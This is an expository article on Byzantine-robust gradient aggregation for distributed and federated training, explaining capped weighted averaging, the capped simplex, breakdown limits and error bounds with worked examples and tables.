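# Byzantine-robust gradient aggregation by capped weighted averaging

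## Averaging gradients when some workers are corrupted

Byzantine-robust gradient aggregation is a family of methods for training one machine-learning model on many computers when some of them may return wrong results. Each computer proposes a change to the model, and a central machine combines the proposals. A single bad proposal can shift an ordinary average to any value, so these methods combine the proposals in a way that is harder to distort. Capped weighted averaging limits the weight that any one computer's proposal can receive in the average, and chooses the weights so that the proposals with significant influence are similar to each other.

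Engineers train a model on many machines mostly because the data or the model is too large for one. Sometimes the data also has to stay on people's phones or inside hospitals, and training under that constraint is called federated learning. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, give Google's Gboard keyboard and healthcare services as examples. It is hard to be sure that strangers' phones will send correct gradients, which is a large part of why researchers study robust aggregation.

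### One round of training

A model has a list of d adjustable numbers, called its parameters and written θ. A loss function measures how badly the model fits a piece of data. The gradient of the loss is a list of d numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as the corresponding parameter increases. A short step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss, and gradient descent takes many such steps.

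With n workers and one server, a round goes like this. The server sends the current θ to every worker. Worker i holds m data samples, computes the gradient of its average loss over them, and sends back the resulting vector gᵢ. The server averages the n vectors and takes a step:

θ_new = θ − γ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)/n

Here γ is the learning rate, which scales the step. Then the next round begins.

The robust version in *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) changes the round only by replacing the average with an aggregation rule F, which is any function that turns n vectors into one. After the last round, the server returns the parameters at which the aggregate was shortest, since a gradient near zero means the loss has levelled off there.

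Other versions change what the workers send. Workers often compute the gradient on a small random batch of their samples to save time. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) analyses a scheme in which each worker can send a running average of its own past gradients. In Zhu's version, workers can train alone for several steps and return the difference between their model and the server's. In every case, the server receives n vectors and outputs one.

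### What a corrupted worker may do

A corrupted, or Byzantine, worker may send any vector. The term "Byzantine" comes from 1982 work by Leslie Lamport and colleagues on unreliable computer systems. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues applied the idea to gradient descent in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017). In their version, corrupted workers have full knowledge of the system, including the other workers' vectors and the server's aggregation rule, before they choose their own vectors, and they can coordinate.

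Few real failures are as bad as the worst-case definition allows. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) lists crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation, unreliable communication channels and deliberate attacks among the causes. The worst-case definition is useful because it covers all of them, so no one has to guess which will occur.

A crashed worker does much less harm. When a vector fails to arrive, Blanchard's server uses the zero vector instead. If f of the n workers crash, the average is 1 − f/n times the average of the remaining workers' vectors, so training slows down but still moves in the right direction.

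Data poisoning lies in between. A poisoned worker runs the correct program on bad data, such as photographs with the wrong labels. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that such a worker must commit to its dataset before training starts and can send only genuine gradients of the loss on some data. A Byzantine worker can instead watch the traffic and switch tactics mid-run. The paper proves that this difference affects stability, meaning how much the trained model's loss can change when one honest sample changes. For convex losses and one strong aggregation rule, poisoning adds instability in proportion to f/(n − f). Byzantine workers, once they make up a third or more of the total, can add at least on the order of √(f/(n − 2f)), which is worse. Any protection against Byzantine workers also protects against poisoned ones,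 but the reverse is not always true.

Analyses usually assume that the server works correctly and that its operator can give it the number of workers n and an upper bound f on how many are corrupted, but not which ones. The corrupted fraction is ε = f/n. The true number may be smaller than f, but *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) points out that the server cannot in general tell exactly f corrupted workers from fewer, so most analyses assume the worst case of f. If the true number is larger, the guarantees no longer apply. The server also has no trustworthy data of its own. Some methods score each worker against a clean dataset, but Ruan and colleagues leave them out of their framework because such a dataset is often unavailable.

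### One worker controls the plain average

Suppose only worker n is corrupted, and whoever controls it wants the average to equal some vector u. It is enough to send

gₙ = n·u − (g₁ + … + gₙ₋₁)

because the other gradients then cancel and the average is n·u/n = u. Blanchard and colleagues prove this for every fixed weighted sum in which all the weights are non-zero, so giving some workers more say than others in advance does not help.

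In an example with five workers and two parameters, the four honest workers send (3, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose average is (1, 0). The fifth worker is corrupted and sends (−9, 0). The average of all five is then (−1, 0), the reverse of the honest average, so the server steps uphill. The corrupted vector is only three times as long as the longest honest one. Yin and colleagues note that a few corrupted workers can still do significant damage by sending moderate values, which are hard to detect.

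An obvious fix is to pick the received vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. Blanchard's group showed that this rule tolerates one corrupted worker but not two. Suppose three honest workers send the numbers 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and two corrupted workers send 101 and 26. The average of the five is 26, and the average is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances, so the rule picks 26. The worker sending 101 moves the average away from the honest values, which lets the other send that average and be selected. Because corrupted workers can collude in this way, a rule is judged against all f of them at once.

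### Centre, spread and distance between weightings

The vector that the server would like to have is the honest mean, the plain average of the n − f honest gradients:

ḡ = (1/(n − f)) · (sum of gᵢ over honest workers i)

In the five-worker example, ḡ = (1, 0). It is the right target because it is the gradient of the honest workers' average loss, which training is meant to reduce. Honest gradients scatter around ḡ because each worker sees only m samples and because workers may hold different kinds of data (heterogeneity).

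The honest gradients can spread more in some directions than in others. Their variance along a unit vector v is the average of their squared distances from ḡ, measured along v. In the example, the deviations from ḡ are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the variance is (4 + 4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2 along the first coordinate, 0.5 along the second and 1.25 along the diagonal between them.

The covariance matrix holds the answers for all directions together. It is the d-by-d matrix

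C = (1/(n − f)) · (sum of (gᵢ − ḡ)(gᵢ − ḡ)ᵀ over honest i)

and the variance along v equals vᵀCv. In the example C has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Two numbers summarise such a matrix. Its spectral norm is the variance in the direction where the spread is largest, here 2. Its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is the average squared distance of the gradients from their mean, here 2.5. The choice between them hardly matters with two coordinates, but it becomes important when there are many. Standard Gaussian noise in d dimensions has variance 1 in every direction, so its covariance has spectral norm 1 and trace d. For a model with a million parameters, a typical noise vector has length about 1,000, but its component along any direction fixed beforehand is typically about 1 in size.

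Zhu and colleagues use this gap to argue for newer aggregation rules. Yin and colleagues had assumed a bound on the trace, and an error bound proportional to the square root of the trace carries a hidden factor of √d that a bound based on the spectral norm avoids. The gap narrows when there are few workers, because n − f gradients can spread in at most n − f − 1 independent directions, so the spectral norm of their covariance is at least the trace divided by n − f − 1.

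Weightings need a measure of distance too. The total variation distance between two weightings is the amount of weight that must move to turn one into the other, or half the sum of the absolute differences. Weighting all five workers equally gives each 0.2, while weighting only the four honest workers equally gives them 0.25 each and the fifth 0. The distance between these weightings is (4 × 0.05 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2. In general, the distance between equal weights on all workers and equal weights on the honest ones is exactly ε. This distance doesn't depend on the gradients. If the fifth worker sent (−9,000,000, 0) instead of (−9, 0), the distance between the weightings would still be 0.2, but the distance between the averages would increase from 2 to about 1.8 million.

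### Why no rule survives half

The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest corrupted fraction at which its error can become unbounded. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) defines the finite version as the fewest inputs that must be altered to push the output arbitrarily far, divided by the number of inputs, n. The mean's breakdown point is 1/n. The median of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 stays between the smallest and largest unaltered numbers if two of the five change, but it can take any value if three do. The median's breakdown point approaches 1/2 as n grows.

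A high breakdown point does not by itself make an aggregation rule useful. A server that always outputs zero never breaks down, as Yin and colleagues remark, but it also never trains the model. Davies and Gather therefore compare only rules for which adding the same vector to every input moves the output by that vector. The highest possible breakdown point among these rules is 1/2.

Their example starts with six numbers: 1.5, 1.8, 1.3 and the same three again. Raising the second three by a large amount λ changes half the inputs, as does lowering the first three by λ. The two resulting samples differ only by a shift of λ, so a rule that respects shifts must give outputs λ apart. At least one of these outputs is therefore λ/2 or more from the rule's output on the original six numbers. Since λ can be arbitrarily large, the error has no limit. The argument depends on the second three numbers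 being an exact copy of the first three, apart from the shift. If one of the raised numbers is 1.51 + λ instead of 1.5 + λ, it is easy to construct a shift-respecting rule whose error stays bounded on that particular sample. But corrupted workers who know all the honest gradients can make the copy exact.

A shorter argument works for gradients and needs no assumption about shifts. Suppose two of four workers are corrupted and the server receives 0, 0, 1, 1. The answer should be 0 if the zeros are honest and 1 if the ones are, but the server receives the same four numbers either way and has no way to distinguish the cases. With a million in place of 1, the error would be a million times larger. Choosing at random doesn't help, because in at least one of the two cases the server would be wrong at least half the time. For whole training procedures, Liu and colleagues prove that when f ≥ n/2,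 no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a result within any fixed distance of the honest workers' optimum.

Robust averaging is possible when fewer than half the workers are corrupted, but the error grows as the corrupted fraction approaches one half. Allouah and colleagues measure this error with a robustness coefficient κ. A rule has coefficient κ if the squared distance between its output and the honest mean never exceeds κ times the variance of the honest gradients, whichever n − f workers are honest. They measure variance by the trace of the covariance matrix, while Boudou and colleagues use its spectral norm, which makes the condition stricter. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) defines the smallest κ that works for a given rule, which gives each rule a single value.

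No rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f), as an example with ten workers illustrates. Suppose f = 3 and the server receives seven zeros and three ones. The seven zeros might come from the honest workers, whose variance would then be zero, so the rule must output 0. But the honest workers might instead have sent four of the zeros and the three ones, which have mean 3/7 and variance 12/49. The output 0 then has squared error 9/49, which is 3/4 of the variance and matches f/(n − 2f) = 3/(10 − 6). With ten workers, the bound is 1/8 for one corrupted worker and 2 for four, and it has no finite value for five.

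### The problem to solve

What remains is a problem about weights. From the n received gradients and the number f, the server must choose weights w₁, …, wₙ, none negative and summing to one, so that

w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

stays near ḡ whatever the corrupted workers send. The weights have to depend on the gradients, because a single corrupted worker can defeat any fixed choice that gives it some weight. The ideal choice would be 1/(n − f) for each honest worker and zero for the rest, and the server cannot make it without knowing who is honest. It can, however, enforce one feature of that choice with no such knowledge, which is that no worker receives more than 1/(n − f).

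## The weight cap and the influence it leaves to corrupted workers

The weightings that respect this limit form a set called the capped simplex, defined by

0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1/(n − f) for every worker i, and w₁ + … + wₙ = 1.

When two of ten workers may be corrupted, no worker can receive more than 1/8 of the weight. This cap allows the plain average, which gives each worker 1/10, and the average of any eight workers, including the eight honest ones.

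The value 1/(n − f) is the smallest cap that allows the honest average. Under a lower cap c, the n − f honest workers could hold at most (n − f)c of the weight, which is less than one, and the rest would have to go to corrupted workers. With eight honest workers and two corrupted ones, for instance, lowering the cap from 0.125 to 0.11 would limit the honest workers to 0.88 of the weight and leave at least 0.12 to the corrupted ones. A higher cap would also allow the honest average, but it would let the corrupted workers hold more weight, with no benefit as long as f is correct.

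### Origin in robust statistics

The constraint comes from the statistical problem of estimating a distribution's mean after an adversary has replaced some of the samples. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) used it in one of the first methods that solve this problem accurately in many dimensions within a reasonable computing time. There are too many large subsets of samples to check each one for agreement among its members. With 30 samples, of which 10 may be bad, there are about 30 million ways to choose the 20 to keep. If each sample instead gets a weight that can vary continuously, a computer can solve the problem in small steps.

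The cap in that paper is 1/((1 − 2ε)N) for N samples. It uses 2ε where the cap for workers uses ε because the number of corrupted samples in that paper is random. This number averages εN and, with enough samples, very probably stays below 2εN. In distributed training, f is already an upper limit on the number of corrupted workers, so it doesn't need to be doubled.

Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients*, use the cap 1/((1 − ε)n), which equals 1/(n − f), and call the permitted weightings ε-deleted distributions. Such a weighting is made by giving every worker weight 1/n, deleting a total weight of ε from any of the workers, and dividing what is left by 1 − ε so that the weights sum to one again. A worker that loses nothing ends up with (1/n)/(1 − ε), which is the cap, and no worker can end up with more. Every permitted weighting w can be made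 this way, by deleting 1/n − (1 − ε)wᵢ from each worker i.

The name "capped simplex" comes from the optimisation literature. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026) uses it for the same set, and *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the set in federated learning.

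### How much weight corrupted workers can hold

At most f workers are corrupted and each holds at most 1/(n − f). Together they therefore hold at most

f · 1/(n − f) = f/(n − f) = ε/(1 − ε),

a bound that Dalalyan and Minasyan (2020), in *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean*, also use. The honest workers hold the rest, which is at least 1 − f/(n − f) = (n − 2f)/(n − f).

If exactly f workers are corrupted, the corrupted mass is also the total variation distance between the server's weighting and the ideal one, which gives each honest worker 1/(n − f) and each corrupted worker zero. Since 1/(n − f) is also the cap, no honest worker can have more than its ideal weight. Turning the server's weighting into the ideal one therefore only requires moving all of the corrupted workers' weight to honest workers. The distance is at most f/(n − f), and Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt prove that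 the same limit applies to any two capped weightings.

| Corrupted fraction ε | Corrupted workers out of 30 | Weight cap | Most weight that corrupted workers can hold | Least weight that honest workers can hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 1/27 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 1/24 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 1/21 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 1/3 | 10 | 1/20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 12 | 1/18 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

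The corrupted mass grows faster than ε because a larger f adds corrupted workers and also raises the cap on each worker's weight. Corrupted workers can hold half the total weight when they make up a third of the workers, and all of it when they make up half, at which point the cap no longer limits their influence.

In these worst cases, the server drops honest workers and keeps corrupted ones, so the corrupted workers hold a larger share of the weight than the ε they hold under the plain average. The capped simplex is useful because it also contains much better weightings than the plain average.

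The cap also limits how unevenly the server can weight the honest workers. Each honest weight is at most 1/(n − f), and the honest weights sum to at least (n − 2f)/(n − f), so when they are rescaled to sum to one, each is at most 1/(n − 2f). With ten workers and f = 2, no honest worker can supply more than a sixth of the honest part of the average. Each remaining honest worker supplies exactly a sixth when the server keeps both corrupted workers and drops two honest ones. A capped average can therefore differ from ḡ both because the corrupted workers pull it away and because up to f honest workers may be missing from it.

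### The shape of the set

With three workers and f = 1, the possible weightings form a triangle in which each corner puts all the weight on one worker. The cap of 1/2 cuts off these corners and leaves a smaller triangle with corners at (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2), the midpoints of the original sides. Each new corner gives the plain average of two workers, and the average of all three lies in the centre.

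The same holds for any n and f. The corners of the capped simplex, which are the points that do not lie between two other points of the set, are the uniform averages over n − f workers. Every other capped weighting is a mixture of corners. If two workers both had weights strictly between zero and the cap, the server could move a little weight from the first to the second, or the same amount from the second to the first. The original weighting would lie halfway between the two results, so it would not be a corner. A corner therefore has at most one weight strictly between zero and the cap. It cannot have exactly one, because the weights sum to one, which is n − f times the cap. So n − f workers are at the cap and f are at zero.

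For example, the weighting (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) of three workers is a mixture of 50% of the average of workers 1 and 2, 30% of the average of workers 1 and 3, and 20% of the average of workers 2 and 3. Parsa and colleagues note that if the server also allows no more than n − f non-zero weights, only the corners remain. Choosing weights then means choosing which f workers to exclude.

The corners make some problems over the set very easy to solve. Suppose each worker has a fixed score sᵢ and the server must choose weights that minimize w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ. It gives the worker with the lowest score as much weight as the cap allows, then the next lowest, and so on. The weight runs out after n − f workers, so the f workers with the highest scores receive none. Oliveira and colleagues apply this to scores that measure how far each vector lies from a fixed centre.

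In the earlier example, five workers sent (3, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−9, 0), whose plain average is (−1, 0). If each worker's score is its squared distance from that average along the first coordinate, the scores are 16, 0, 4, 4 and 64. With f = 1, the server drops the fifth worker, the corrupted one, and the remaining four average to the honest mean (1, 0). This was easy partly because the scores stayed fixed. If the server instead measures distances from its own weighted average, the scores change whenever the weights do.

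Dalalyan and Minasyan show that any convex function of the weights, meaning one whose graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points, reaches its largest value over the set of allowed weights at a corner. The distance between the aggregate and ḡ is convex in the weights, so for any given gradients, some plain average of n − f of them is as far from ḡ as any capped average can be.

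### Bounded weight with unbounded error

Let b be the corrupted mass, c the weighted average of the corrupted workers' vectors, and h the weighted average of the honest ones, with each group's weights rescaled to sum to one. The aggregate misses the honest mean by

b(c − ḡ) + (1 − b)(h − ḡ).

The cap limits b but not c. Suppose there are ten workers with f = 2, and all eight honest workers send the same gradient ḡ. The two corrupted workers both send a vector of length M, and the server gives them the largest weight the cap allows, 0.25 in total. The second term is then zero, and the first is a quarter of the distance from ḡ to the corrupted vector. When M is large, the aggregate moves by about M/4. Since the corrupted workers can make M as large as they like, the cap alone does not bound the error.

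The cap does not distinguish good weightings from bad ones. If two of ten workers are corrupted, then of the 45 ways to keep eight workers, 28 keep both corrupted workers, 16 keep one, and only one excludes both. The cap also allows the plain average, which Blanchard and colleagues showed a single corrupted worker can control.

Rejecting every vector that lies too far from the others limits M too weakly in high dimensions, as Dalalyan and Minasyan illustrate with standard Gaussian noise. An honest vector then lies about √d from the mean, so the server has to accept vectors at that distance. The corrupted workers can all send the same vector at distance √d without standing out. The honest deviations point in different directions and largely cancel, but the corrupted ones add up and move the average of the accepted vectors by about ε√d. With a million parameters and ε = 0.1, this is about 100.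 The best possible estimator keeps this part of the error to a constant times ε, regardless of d. To get near that, the server has to limit the spread of the weighted gradients along every direction, which it can do by bounding the spectral norm of their weighted covariance.

### When the server's f is wrong

The operator rarely knows how many workers are corrupted and has to guess a number, f̂, which makes the cap 1/(n − f̂).

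If the server underestimates the number of corrupted workers, the cap rules out the ideal weighting, which divides all the weight equally among the honest workers. Suppose four of 16 workers are corrupted and the server assumes three. The cap is then 1/13, so the 12 honest workers can receive at most 12/13 of the weight, and the corrupted workers receive at least 1/13. In general, if f of n workers are corrupted and the server assumes a smaller number f̂, the corrupted workers receive at least (f − f̂)/(n − f̂) of the weight. If they all send the same very distant vector, no choice of weights can keep the error bounded.

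Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, study how a wrong guess f̂ of the number of corrupted workers affects aggregation rules in general. They prove that a rule can have a finite robustness coefficient κ against f̂ corrupted workers but no finite κ against any larger number. One example is the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which deletes the f̂ largest and f̂ smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. If more than f̂ workers send huge values, some of those values survive the deletion. For some loss functions, training with such a rule then diverges from any starting point and with any constant learning rate. Some rules avoid this problem because they take no guess as input. One is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the received vectors.

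If the guess f̂ is too high, the set still contains the ideal weighting but also includes worse ones. The corrupted workers can hold up to f/(n − f̂) of the weight. With four of 16 workers corrupted, raising the guess from four to seven raises this limit from 0.33 to 0.44. The server can also exclude more honest workers, so the distance from the ideal weighting can exceed the corrupted workers' weight. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt prove a bound for two weightings with different caps, which limits this distance to f̂/(n − f), or 0.58 in this case.

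No rule avoids this loss of accuracy. Chen and colleagues prove that any rule with a finite coefficient against f̂ corrupted workers has κ of at least f̂/(n − f − f̂) when the true number is f. When f̂ = f, this is the earlier bound f/(n − 2f), and a similar example shows why it holds. Suppose all 16 workers are honest, but the server guesses that seven are corrupted. If nine workers send 0 and seven send 1, the server must again output 0, in case only the nine are honest. The true mean is 7/16 and the variance is 63/256, so the squared error of 49/256 is 7/9 of the variance, which matches the formula. A server that correctly guessed zero would have averaged all 16 values and made no error. Chen and colleagues also construct a rule whose coefficient is within a factor of 84 of the lower bound, so the formula describes how the best achievable error grows, although the constant is large.

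This limitation also affects training. If G² is an upper bound on the variance of the honest gradients, then for some loss functions the average squared length of the honest mean gradient does not settle below f̂G²/(n − f − f̂). The corrupted workers in the proof compute their updates honestly, but the server still ignores f̂ honest workers whose data differ from everyone else's.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 16 workers and the trimmed mean. Corrupted workers sent random noise. A few classes dominated each worker's images in the runs with very different data, while every worker had a more even mixture in the runs with similar data. The table gives the percentage of images the trained model classified correctly.

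| Server's guess f̂ | None corrupted, very different data | None corrupted, similar data | Four corrupted, very different data | Four corrupted, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

With ten classes, random guessing gets about 10% accuracy. Missing one corrupted worker out of four was enough to ruin training, even though the attack, random noise, was crude. Overestimating the number of corrupted workers lowered accuracy by about two percentage points when the workers had similar data, and by up to 22 when their data were very different. The experiment did not include capped weighting, but the lower bound on κ applies to any rule that is robust to f̂ corrupted workers.

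These numbers bear on a disagreement about how many corrupted workers the operator should assume. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping the guess as close to the true number as possible without going below it. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) finds the same pattern for two other rules, whose coefficients rise with the guess, but suggests that in practice the operator assume the largest number the rule can resist. This protects against guessing too low and loses little accuracy when the workers have similar data, but it can reduce accuracy nearly as much as a moderately successful attack when their data differ a lot.

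Dalalyan and Minasyan choose the guess from the data. They compute an estimate for each of a series of corrupted fractions, from high to low, and draw a ball around each estimate whose radius is the theoretical error bound for that fraction. They keep lowering the fraction as long as all the balls so far share a common point. Every ball for a fraction at or above the true one very probably contains the true mean, so the procedure does not stop before it reaches the true fraction. If it continues below the true fraction, the chosen ball still overlaps the ball for the true fraction, so the estimate cannot be far off. The resulting error bound is about three times as large as when the fraction is known.

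The method needs independent samples without heavy tails and a corrupted fraction below about 0.28. It also needs at least an upper bound on the spread of the honest samples to calculate the size of the balls. Gradients from workers with different data may not meet these conditions. In distributed learning, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026) still lists adapting to an unknown corrupted fraction as an open problem.

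### Why some theory removes slightly more than f

Even with a correct f, some analyses choose a cap of 1/(n − k) with k slightly larger than f. Oliveira and colleagues estimate the mean of the honest samples' distribution, which may have heavy tails. A few honest samples will then lie very far from the mean by chance, and they can distort the estimate much as corrupted ones do. The extra k − f leaves room to remove them too.

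They set k = ⌈(1 + η)f⌉ + ⌈log(3/δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, η is a small margin such as 0.1, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 samples, f = 100 and δ = 0.01, this gives k = 110 + 6 = 116. The corrupted mass can then reach 100/884, or 0.113, which is only slightly more than the 0.111 possible with k = f.

The same formula doesn't work with few workers. For n = 10 and f = 2, it gives k = 9, but the guarantee requires k to be less than n/3. A server that aims to estimate ḡ, the average of the gradients the honest workers actually computed, doesn't need k to be larger than f, because unusual honest gradients are part of that average.

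## Why small spread turns bounded weight into bounded error

A few distant gradients can pull an average far, but they also increase the spread of the gradients being averaged. A server that accepts only weights that keep this spread small therefore limits how far corrupted workers can move the average.

For weights w, let g_w be the aggregate w₁g₁ + … + wₙgₙ. The weighted covariance describes how the gradients spread around it, with each gradient counted by its weight:

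C_w = w₁(g₁ − g_w)(g₁ − g_w)ᵀ + … + wₙ(gₙ − g_w)(gₙ − g_w)ᵀ

Its spectral norm, written ‖C_w‖, is a variance, so √‖C_w‖ is a standard deviation. With C again standing for the covariance of the honest gradients, every weighting in the capped simplex satisfies

‖g_w − ḡ‖ ≤ √(f/(n − 2f)) · (√‖C_w‖ + √‖C‖).

The left side is the aggregation error. The bound follows from Lemmas 2.2 and 2.3 of Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, and the proof has three steps.

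### Removing a little weight

Start with numbers instead of vectors. They carry weights that sum to one, their weighted mean is 0, and their standard deviation is σ. Remove a fraction η of the weight and rescale the rest. Let a be the mean of the removed part and b the mean of what remains. The overall mean was 0, so

ηa + (1 − η)b = 0, which gives a = −b(1 − η)/η.

When η is small, the removed part must have been far away for b to differ much from 0. That distance shows up in the variance, which is at least what it would be if each part sat entirely at its own mean:

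σ² ≥ ηa² + (1 − η)b² = b²(1 − η)/η.

Rearranging gives |b| ≤ σ√(η/(1 − η)). Removing a fifth of the weight can therefore move the mean by at most half a standard deviation. Eight zeros and two fives reach this limit. Their mean is 1 and their standard deviation is 2, and removing the fives moves the mean to 0. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt point out that two-valued distributions like this one always reach the limit, so no smaller factor works in general.

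For vectors, let v be the direction in which the mean moves. The gradients' components along v are scalars with variance at most the spectral norm of the gradients' covariance matrix, so the same bound holds with the square root of that norm in place of σ.

### Comparing two weightings

Now take two weightings p and q at total variation distance η. Give each worker the smaller of its two weights. These smaller weights sum to 1 − η, and rescaling them produces a third weighting r, the part that p and q have in common. Removing a fraction η of the weight from p gives r, and so does removing a fraction η from q. By the first step, the mean under r is close to the mean under p and also to the mean under q, so the last two cannot be far apart:

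‖g_p − g_q‖ ≤ √(η/(1 − η)) · (√‖C_p‖ + √‖C_q‖).

The third step applies this to the server's weighting and the ideal one, which gives 1/(n − f) to each honest worker. Under the cap their distance is at most η = f/(n − f), or ε/(1 − ε). Then 1 − η = (n − 2f)/(n − f), and

η/(1 − η) = f/(n − 2f) = ε/(1 − 2ε),

which is the factor in the bound.

The bound has two square roots because a capped average can leave out honest workers and include corrupted ones. Removing the omitted honest workers from the ideal weighting leaves the part it shares with the server's weighting, and the resulting error depends on the honest spread. Removing the corrupted workers from the server's weighting leaves the same common part, with an error that depends on the weighted spread. *Spectral signatures and efficient certifiability* (2025), a set of University of Washington lecture notes, derives a bound of the same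 form by splitting the squared error directly into a part from corrupted workers and a part from missing honest workers.

These steps don't assume that the gradients are random, independent or alike, so the bound holds for any n vectors of which at most f come from corrupted workers.

### Choosing the weights with the smallest spread

The server cannot compute C without knowing who is honest, but it can compute C_w for any weights it likes. Suppose it picks the weights in the capped simplex that make ‖C_w‖ as small as possible. The ideal weighting also lies in the capped simplex, and its weighted covariance is C. The minimum is therefore no larger than ‖C‖, and the bound becomes

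‖g_w − ḡ‖ ≤ 2√(f/(n − 2f)) · √‖C‖, or ‖g_w − ḡ‖² ≤ (4f/(n − 2f)) · ‖C‖.

The aggregate lies within 0.71 standard deviations of the honest mean when a tenth of the workers are corrupted, within 1.15 when a fifth are, and within 2.83 when two fifths are. The standard deviation here is that of the honest gradients in the direction where they spread most.

Minimizing ‖C_w‖ is difficult because it is not a convex function of the weights, but an approximate minimum is often good enough. If the server finds weights for which ‖C_w‖ is four times ‖C‖, the multiplier rises from 2 to 3. If the operator knows an upper limit on the honest spread, the server can check any weights it finds by computing ‖C_w‖ and putting that value and the limit into the bound. The University of Washington notes call this a certificate, because a small spectral norm guarantees that outliers have not moved the mean far. When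 the norm is too large, the server can look for outliers along the direction of largest spread.

### Near and far corrupted gradients

The further corrupted workers move the aggregate, the more they add to the weighted variance. Suppose they hold a total weight b and all send the same vector, at distance D from the weighted mean of the honest gradients. This moves the aggregate by bD along the line between the two points and adds b(1 − b)D² to the weighted variance along that line. To move the aggregate by s, they need D = s/b, which adds s²(1 − b)/b to the variance, or 3s² if they hold a quarter of the weight.

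If Byzantine workers send gradients very far from the others, the variance exceeds that of the ideal weighting, and the server can reduce it by choosing other weights. If their gradients are close enough to remain in the average, their small share of the weight limits the error they cause.

Outliers could avoid adding much variance in any one direction by each pointing in a different direction, but then their contributions to the average largely cancel. The textbook chapter *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* concludes that an algorithm only has to detect groups of outliers that push the mean the same way, not every outlier. Such groups produce a large variance.

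### Ten gradients on a line

In an example with a single parameter, four honest workers send 0, four honest workers send 2, and two corrupted workers both send x. The honest mean and variance are both 1. With n = 10 and f = 2, the bound limits the error to 2√(2/6), or about 1.15.

In one dimension, the variance is a concave function of the weights, meaning it never falls below the straight line between its values at any two weightings. Its minimum over the capped simplex therefore occurs at a corner, so the server only has to compare averages of eight workers.

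Take x to be at least 1, since smaller values give a mirror image. If the server keeps both corrupted values, the variance is lowest when it drops two of the 0s. It then averages two 0s, four 2s and two copies of x, which have mean 1 + x/4 and variance

1 − x/2 + 3x²/16.

The eight honest values have variance 1. The expression above is less than 1 when x is below 8/3, so the server keeps both corrupted values up to that point and drops both beyond it. Keeping only one of them never gives the smallest variance.

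| Corrupted value x | Lowest variance with both corrupted values kept | Aggregate | Error | Error of the plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 1.375 | 0.375 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2.6 | 0.97 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 1,826 | 1 | 0 | 19.8 |

The error grows to 2/3 as x approaches 8/3 and then falls to zero. The plain average has no such limit, since its error is (x − 1)/5. (On the other side of the mean, the server keeps the corrupted values down to −2/3.)

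Near x = 8/3, about 0.42 of the error comes from the corrupted values, and the other 0.25 comes from the two honest 0s that the server dropped to make room for them. Dropping honest values also explains why the plain average does better in the first three rows. Minimising the variance selects the tightest cluster, and a few corrupted workers can make one group of honest workers look tighter by sending a value close to theirs. The method gives up some accuracy against mild corruption to limit the worst-case error.

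### How close this is to the best possible

The robustness coefficient κ expresses this worst case as a bound on the ratio of squared error to honest variance. Minimising the spectral norm over the capped simplex gives κ = 4f/(n − 2f), even in the stricter version of κ that measures variance by the spectral norm. This holds whichever n − f workers are honest, because the capped simplex includes the uniform weighting on every set of n − f workers.

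No rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f). Allouah and colleagues prove this for every n and f by generalising the earlier example of seven zeros and three ones to n − f zeros and f ones. The rule must again output 0. If the ones are honest, the squared error is f²/(n − f)² and the honest variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)², so their ratio is f/(n − 2f). With one coordinate, the trace and the spectral norm are equal, so the limit applies to both versions of κ. Exact minimisation is therefore within a factor of four of the best possible squared error, or a factor of two in distance, for every n and every f below n/2.

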